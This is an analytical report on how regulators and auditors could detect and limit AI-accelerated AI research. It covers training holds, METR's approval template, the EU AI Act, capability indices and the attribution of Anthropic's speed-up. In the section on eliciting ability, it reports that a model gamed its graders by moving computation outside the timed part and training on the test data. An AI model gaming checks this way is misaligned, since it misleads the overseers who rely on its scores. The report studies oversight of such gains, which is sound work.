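Research can continue while training is on hold. Kaplan notes, as summarized by Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the accumulated unused methods an overhang. These methods could leak, or other companies or governments could steal them. If the industry relaxes the limit, or one company breaks it, companies no longer bound by it could very quickly reach roughly the point they would have reached without it.

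An overhang can produce the jump that a gain threshold is meant to prevent. Suppose better methods normally triple efficiency every year, and a developer pauses its training runs for two years while research continues. The first run after the pause can use methods that are 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient as those in the last model, far over a limit of three, even though research never sped up. The same happens on a smaller scale when an assessor orders a developer to leave out a change, because the developer still knows the method.

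Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. A hold still delays more capable models, and the overhang makes the hold harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. The industry might also keep the limits or lift them gradually, which would avoid a sudden catch-up. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, and developers could then tighten the standard. In their view, leaving out post-training makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, unless the proposal displaces something better. They think that risk is smaller than the benefit of having a first real standard to build on.

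Their support is qualified, though. They find it plausible that today's raw models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems despite the limit on loss.

They would favour the proposal much more if it also limited progress in pretraining methods. Such a limit would apply to research, where there is no large run to forecast. In the running example, an assessor could look at the loss of fixed-size pilots. The AI-suggested method lowered that loss from 2.205 to 2.160 with 100 units, and the assessor could count this improvement towards the limit even if the developer never started the full run. However, the limit would give the developer a reason to hide good results, and it would miss methods that help only at larger scale.

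Another way to limit research is to restrict its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and move some compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach also creates an overhang, because companies could move the compute back.

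Stein-Perlman also prefers compute caps, and further objects to any hold that lasts until it is safe to resume, arguing that nobody knows how to get strong evidence of safety and researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If so, a meaningfully strict milestone could make a temporary hold permanent, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to accept an easier one. Davidmanheim would set a higher burden of proof, stopping all training until the industry has agreed on rules.

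### METR's template for approving a scale-up

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows how a company could build forecasts into its approval process. It is a template for developers behind the frontier, with most of the numbers left blank. A company that adopts it fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to exceed preset benchmark scores. Every three to six months, the company discusses these estimates with an outside auditor.

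Once a model reaches those scores, the company must write a safety case before each further scale-up, arguing from test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour that the next model won't pass a dangerous level of ability for which the company lacks safeguards. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the safety case, and the company must not continue development beyond the scale the reviewers have approved. If the company cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it must put the safeguards in place or stop until it can.

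The template also requires security against theft to be ready before the company develops a model with the dangerous ability, while most safety measures can wait until just before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company. An assessor who has put a run on hold could likewise let it start once the weights would be secure, and require most safety measures only before the model is used.

The template limits dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon, not gains. But it requires a full evaluation after each fourfold increase in effective compute. If the last evaluated model had used the old method and 10²⁵ operations, the planned run would need a new evaluation at a multiplier of 6.3 but not at 2.5. A forecast that is too low could therefore delay the evaluation that would have revealed the error, at most until the next six-monthly evaluation, which the template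 also requires. METR itself warns that the measures may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models.

### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act can require a developer to notify regulators before a training run ends. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will meet it. According to the preamble, developers can know before training is complete that a model will cross the threshold because they allocate compute well in advance. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the hypothetical run would cross the threshold once the developer added post-training to its plan.

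The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof only for the model's classification. It can train the model without permission and without waiting for the Commission's answer.

The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. An amending regulation postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,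 2026).

Its capacity is small by comparison. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. Those inquiries concern existing systems, so they don't show how the Commission would respond to notice of a planned run.

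Compute is easy to forecast, so it is a practical trigger for a notice, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. In the running example, the developer could cut its run to 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, stay below the EU threshold, and still produce a model with three times the effective compute of the old method's full run. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but the developer would have no automatic duty to report it.

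Frontier models may also need less compute than many people assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far fewer. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of them. The statement doesn't include how many were above 10²⁵.

### Gains that need no new training run

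A permit for training runs can't control what people do with models that already exist. A developer can make a model more capable without another training run by giving it better tools, letting it reason for longer, having several copies work together, or letting it try a task many times. Suppose a model completes 11 per cent of tasks on a single attempt. If its attempts were independent and a program could recognise a correct result, the model would complete about 69 per cent of the tasks within ten attempts. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would usually be smaller.

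AI research assistance can also produce some of these gains, for instance when one agent writes better tools for another. An assessor who reviews only pretraining would miss them. Extending the permit to reinforcement learning would cover one large gap, but developers run reinforcement learning in many small rounds, and reviewing each one beforehand would be slow. They change a model's tools and the extra computing it gets during use even more often. METR's template addresses this by requiring a new evaluation at least every six months, whether or not the company has trained a larger model.

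## Measuring a jump once the model exists

An after-training test starts once the developer has a post-trained model. The assessor brings out as much of the model's ability as possible, scores the model on the same scale as earlier ones, fits a trend to the earlier models and checks whether the new one lies above that trend. If it does, the assessor still has to find out whether ability has jumped once or is now rising faster.

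### Bringing out the model's full ability

Weak elicitation hides part of a new model's improvement. If the older model was the one weakly elicited, the improvement looks larger than it was. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, includes an example in which models had to speed up a kernel. With the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. Opus 4.6 had reached 427 times with an experimental scaffold.

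Assessors should retest older models whenever the tools or settings improve. Anthropic reran its tests on Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text when they could handle a million. Its capability trend uses each model's best result across different levels of reasoning effort.

Some high scores come from cheating. In a task to speed up language model training, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part that the grader timed. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such runs, and people checked the best remaining ones.

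Even a careful test may give only a lower bound on a model's capability. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's performance on cyberattack exercises was still improving when it reached the token limit.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale, and predicts each score with an S-shaped curve:

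score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope s varies by benchmark and is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Those scores cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The gaps matter little as long as enough models overlap, because two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models tested on benchmarks from both sets. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The public ECI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

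The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks, where the best models score close to the maximum, are a problem. An improvement that raises a score from 50 to 73 per cent on a benchmark of medium difficulty would raise it only from 95 to 98 per cent on an easy one. A few wrong answers in the benchmark's key could hide a gain that small. An index can avoid this only if somebody keeps adding harder benchmarks.

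Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version, AECI, are below Mythos Preview's level, which makes the model's score less certain. A separate set of automated research tasks had become too easy to show that the model fell short of the company's threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

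A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on real software problems and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking, and Anthropic calls it the greatest uncertainty in AECI. AECI isn't directly comparable with the public ECI. Todd's best guess at the reason, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the ECI. Todd would watch AECI more closely, because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop in AI research.

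### The limit of three on this scale

Ho and colleagues provide a rough way to convert the invented limit of three into index points. They estimated how much ability rises with training compute in three families of Llama models, using a single training recipe within each family. On average, tripling the compute added 0.18 units of ability, or about 4.4 points on the public index. Estimates for the individual families range from 3 to 5 points.

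If a gain from better methods converts to points in the same way, a model at the limit would score about 4.4 points above the old method's model. A model trained with the AI-suggested method in the running example, which has an invented multiplier of 6.3, would score about 7.4 points above the old method's model, only 3 points more than the model at the limit.

Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the top model in its data for December 2025, is almost 7 points wide (151.5 to 158.4), so one index score would be weak evidence about whether the run had exceeded its limit. The conversion is also uncertain because it comes from older models and from differences in compute rather than methods.

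### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its AECI index to test whether the rate of progress had changed. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company plotted only the Claude models that had set a new high score when they came out, and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before.

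The company tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview. Notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the slopes in points per year:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope barely depends on the breakpoint, but the later one more than doubles if the break is at Opus 4.6. That later slope is based on very little data, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only about two months before Mythos Preview. If each score had an error of 3 points (an invented figure), a slope calculated from two models two months apart would have an error of about 25 points a year. The ratio of 4.3 is therefore the least reliable of the three. Of the other two, 2.0 matches the factor in Anthropic's policy and 1.86 falls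 short of it, so the choice of breakpoint alone could determine whether progress had doubled.

Anthropic checked the result by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, to calculate error bars. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. Finally, it repeated the analysis at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new. It concluded that the bend was real but that its size varied significantly with the data and method.

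It also concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, and gave four reasons:

- Staff who had worked on the advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects the research that went into Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models.
- Staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which the company calculated would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two.
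- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when the company looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says it can't publish the details because they would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information. It also said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### One large model or a faster trend

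Anthropic did not know in April whether later models would continue the steeper slope. Its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, did not continue it, scoring about 1 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above that trend. This is what one would expect if Mythos Preview was an exceptional model rather than the start of faster progress.

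However, Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because the method counts only models that set a new high score. The old trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so it would have taken about five months to reach Mythos Preview's level. During those months, the fit would have excluded any model exactly on the old trend. An assessor should therefore plot every major release, including those that return to the old trend, and compare models of similar size where possible.

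Later evidence suggests that the bend reflects more than one model. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well, while a jump alone did not. With so few models, the estimated change in slope still depends on how much of the rise the assessor treats as a jump.

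### The acceleration of April 2024

The same method finds an earlier break across the whole industry. Ho and colleagues used the program to estimate the breakpoint, which came out as April 2024. Before then, the best models improved by 0.352 units a year on the original scale. Afterwards they improved by 0.689 units a year, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI found almost the same acceleration, 90 per cent, on the ECI. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

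Ho and colleagues published the finding at the end of 2025, about 20 months after the break, and Epoch AI's data include a model from 17 December of that year. Part of the delay came from building the index rather than from the statistics. But an assessor relying on the team's automatic detector would have missed the break even then, because the detector required a ratio of 2.

The timing also shows that an estimated breakpoint doesn't identify a cause. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Two lines fitted to noisy data can easily meet a few months too early, so reasoning models may still be the main explanation.

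Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings. If so, the acceleration was large in the skills developers were training and may have been much smaller in others.

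The timing of the break also differed between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments begun that year, points out that the 2024 break came mainly from OpenAI's models, which then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's models show no break that year but a similar one in late 2025. An assessor who applies a gain threshold to one developer therefore needs that developer's own trend as well as the industry's.

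### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

Pretraining loss can also be tested for a break, and it has no maximum score at which to saturate. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on its own held-out code. Pachocki published the figures in November 2026, and METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

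A change that large is unlikely to be noise in a single score, but the ratio depends heavily on how normal the slow period was. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it wasn't. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in similar terms. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

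If the stall only postponed progress, the assessor should compare the new rate with the average over the whole period. METR's two slopes give an average fall of about 0.045 a year from 2022 to November 2026, and the recent rate is three to four times that. This would still be a large acceleration, but it should fade once OpenAI has used up the delayed research. A few more models would help show whether it does.

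The measurement could partly explain the shape of the curve. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve, but worries that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens raise the average loss per token, so the change could have hidden some progress during the slow period, though it could not have caused a sudden improvement in 2026.

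Benchmark indices don't show the same break, which is also puzzling. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposed on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better raw model may not gain as much from long reasoning as its loss would suggest. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question. This might explain why loss broke its trend but the ECI and METR's own index, MCI, did not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

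For a gain threshold, the most important missing information is training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the published chart with compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. With only dates, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods or calculate a compute multiplier.

### How long a doubled rate can go unnoticed

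An invented example shows why a slope test is slow. A developer's models have been improving by 15 index points a year, and the rate suddenly doubles to 30. The developer releases a model every two months, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. After t months, the expected excess over the old trend is

(30 − 15) × t / 12 = 1.25 × t points

Suppose the assessor requires an excess of two standard deviations, or 6 points. The expected excess reaches that level after 4.8 months, between the second and third models.

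| Model after the change | Months | Expected excess | Chance of scoring more than 6 points above the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.5 points | 12% |
| Second | 4 | 5.0 points | 37% |
| Third | 6 | 7.5 points | 69% |
| Fourth | 8 | 10.0 points | 91% |

The third model is the first expected to show the change, and its score still has a 31 per cent chance of falling short. By then the developer has made a normal year's progress in six months.

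This calculation assumes that the assessor knows the old trend exactly. If the assessor must estimate it from nine earlier models with the same spacing and noise, uncertainty in the estimate raises the required excess to 8.3 points at the third model and 8.9 at the fourth. The change is then first expected to show at the fourth model, after eight months.

Ho and colleagues' method was faster in simulations, detecting a doubled rate within two to three months under moderate noise. But in simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, and this false-alarm rate ranged from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend the method for flagging cases that need further investigation. In the invented example, the two-standard-deviation rule would raise a false alarm for only about 2 per cent of models if the assessor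 knew the old trend.

The delay also makes a finding of no acceleration less conclusive. Anthropic reasons that if AECI shows no acceleration, AI can't be causing one, so the index is useful for ruling the problem out. But in the invented example, a doubling that began three months ago would probably not show up yet. A model on the old trend is therefore good evidence against a doubling that started a year earlier, but weak evidence against one that started in the past few months.

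### Telling a step from a steeper slope

Telling a one-time step from a faster rate takes longer than detecting the excess. In the invented example, a doubled rate would put the first three models 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above the old trend, while a single step of 5 points would put all three 5 points above it. Both average 5 points, and with an error of 3 points per model, the two patterns differ by only 1.2 standard deviations. The difference first exceeds two standard deviations with the fifth model, ten months after the change.

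An assessor who has to act sooner can use other evidence. If the developer trained the first model with far more compute than usual, a step is the more likely explanation. Scores for unreleased models and checkpoints add data between releases. But checkpoints from the same run share most of their training, so they shouldn't count as separate models.

### Abilities found after release

A model's measured ability can keep rising after training ends, as people find better prompts and tools. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview before its release. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. Still, the answers show how much some respondents expected the model to gain from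 better tools alone.

Such gains can distort a trend. Suppose a new scaffold adds 6 points to a model's score six months after release. If the assessor dates the higher score to the scaffold's discovery, ability appears to jump even though no new model was released. If the next model is tested with the new scaffold and its predecessors aren't, the scaffold's 6 points are counted as part of that model's improvement. The assessor should retest the older models with the new scaffold, date each result by the model's release, and refit the trend. The corrected trend may show that an earlier model had already exceeded the limit while staff were using it.

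## Estimating how much of a measured jump came from AI

A model can score well above the old trend because the developer bought more chips, hired more people or had a good idea without AI help. A jump counts toward a gain threshold only if AI assistance contributed to it, so the assessor also has to estimate that contribution. An experiment can provide some of the evidence before training, but afterwards most of it comes from records, surveys and models of how research works.

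### Removing a change from a pilot run

In an ablation, researchers remove one component, train again and compare the results. In the running example, the developer has already done this by training each pilot with and without the AI-suggested method. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the method must have caused any difference in loss beyond random variation.

The answer is less clear if the recipe contains several changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person proposed a second method, and that each method alone has a multiplier of 2 but the two together reach only 2.5 because their gains overlap. Removing the AI's method from the full recipe lowers the multiplier from 2.5 to 2, so the method seems to be worth a factor of 1.25. Adding it to the old recipe first makes it look worth a factor of 2. Splitting the overlap evenly gives each method a factor of 1.58. A rule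 has to specify which calculation applies.

An ablation measures what the method contributed, which may differ from what the AI system contributed. If a researcher would have found the same method a month later, the AI system saved a month of work, however large the method's measured effect. To judge whether and when staff would have found the method themselves, an assessor needs the agent's logs, the instructions it received and some idea of what the staff were already trying.

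An ablation on small pilots also underestimates the benefit of a change that helps more at scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, but it later became crucial in large ones.

The developer can still run small ablations after it has trained the full model. But repeating the comparison at full size would take another 10²⁵ operations, as many as the original training run. Even that rerun would remove only the method being tested and keep everything else that AI systems had helped the staff build.

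### Measuring help across a whole company

The closest equivalent to an ablation for everyday AI help is a trial in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it. In METR's early 2025 trial, software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). METR's later data show some evidence of a speed-up, but METR considers that evidence very weak. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure time for developers who ran several agents at once. The timing problem will grow as more people work this way.

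Surveys are cheaper but harder to trust. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the trial found a slowdown. That estimate is of value, while the trial measured speed, but the contrast is a reason for caution about survey estimates.

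Anthropic's staff surveys have had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Respondents may not agree on what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, under which the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed. By that standard, the post considers a fourfold gain at Anthropic very unlikely.

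Company records don't rely on self-reports, but they measure output rather than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every economic model in the analysis implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

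### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to separate AI's contribution from other causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

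*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access to Anthropic as unprecedented. That access included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

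Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

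METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal ability index:

| Estimate | New pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

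The 95 per cent interval covers the uncertainty within one method. The wider range shows how much the estimate changes with the method, so it is the better guide to how much an outsider should trust the 1.9. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most research.

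METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but that other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025.

The 80 per cent is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI added 0.72, and the pace without it would have been about 1.18. On this reading, AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, rather than 1.9 times.

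### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The 4- to 9-fold labour speed-up that Cotra infers from doubled progress applies only to the start of the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last, and AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary labour speed-up is about 10-fold, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold.

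The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. With even splits between methods and training compute, and between labour and research compute, an overall pace of r times the old one requires labour to become (2r − 1)² times as productive, before any adjustment for harder discoveries:

| Overall pace | Pace of improvement in methods | Labour productivity |
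|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, so its assessment is compatible with anything from a modest productivity gain to a very large one. The table also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and that research compute kept growing at its old rate. Its results depend on the normal pace of improvement in methods, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold.

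### Chips bought because AI made researchers faster

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption about research compute, which runs experiments rather than the final training run. The argument uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive (an invented figure). If research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 3^0.55 = 1.83 times as fast. But the researchers now have three times as many experiments to run. If extra chips cost no more than existing ones, the company gets the most from its money by tripling research compute as well. That multiplies the speed of progress by another 3^0.45 = 1.64, making it 1.83 × 1.64 = 3 times as fast overall.

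On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and compute for 45 per cent, whatever the initial gain in productivity. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that this splits the 80 per cent METR estimated for AI into 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for research compute. The other 20 per cent remains attributed to other factors.

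Extra compute would also reduce the labour speed-up that Cotra's argument requires. In Greenblatt's model, tripling the pace at which methods improve requires researchers to become 7.4 times as productive if compute doesn't increase in response, but only 3 times as productive if it does. The lower number is much easier to reconcile with the surveys and with Kwa's estimate.

The interviews give Tadepalli some support. One Anthropic researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in research compute.

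Davidson disagrees on the facts, writing that labour has accelerated but compute growth has not. Spending figures allow a rough check. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates fourfold annual growth. If total compute grew fourfold in a year and research compute tripled on top of that, research compute would have grown 12-fold and its share of the total would have tripled. That is possible only if research began with a third of the total or less. A smaller increase, or one spread over a longer period, would be easier to reconcile with the spending figures. But these figures combine research with training and serving customers, so they can't settle the question.

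Tadepalli concedes that the price of extra compute probably isn't constant, because the company has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers. If the price rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI accounts for more of the jump. Barlark reports that, by Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Research compute in the example would then grow only about 1.4-fold instead of 3-fold. Tadepalli finds such a small response implausible after a full year, given how closely frontier developers watch their compute.

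Even if Tadepalli is right about the quantities, the extra compute may still count as AI's contribution. In the example, removing the AI help but keeping the extra chips would lower the pace from 3 to 1.64. If the company bought those chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, removing the AI help would remove the chips too, and the pace would fall to 1. The second comparison seems right for a gain threshold, which concerns how far the developer would have got without AI. Tadepalli allows that METR may also have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute.

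This wouldn't apply to chips that the company had ordered before its agents became useful, if it would have used them for research anyway. An assessor needs dated records of what the company bought and how it allocated its compute, since interviews a year later are unlikely to establish why it made each decision. Tadepalli's division is useful to someone deciding what to restrict even if AI prompted every purchase, because a cap that kept research compute at its old level would cut the pace in the example from 3 to 1.83.

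### Other explanations for the steeper trend

Both sides of that dispute assume that AI caused most of the acceleration, but part of the rise could come from Claude Mythos Preview being an unusually large model. The earlier alternative fit, with a jump at Mythos Preview and then a slope 1.63 times the old one, leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI. dprkay gets a ratio of 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the jump.

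Such a delay makes sense if AI is the cause, because a model can't speed up research until staff have learned to use it. But the delay also makes an acceleration that began in October 2025 harder to attribute to AI, because the help would have had to come from models much weaker than Mythos Preview. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

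A jump with no change of slope is harder to defend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could fit this reading, but argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule it out. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

nostalgebraist accepts the steeper slope but suspects that Anthropic's break in late 2025 had the same cause as OpenAI's in 2024. Coding agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them, and the usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If each company sped up once, and by a similar amount, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. Davidson also thinks that some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

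The index can't separate a late gain due to reinforcement learning from a gain due to coding agents, because both would make the line steeper at about the same time. Interviews and internal experiments might, but the researchers in the published interviews give different explanations. By dprkay's count, 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. Another favours a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

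### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

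In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

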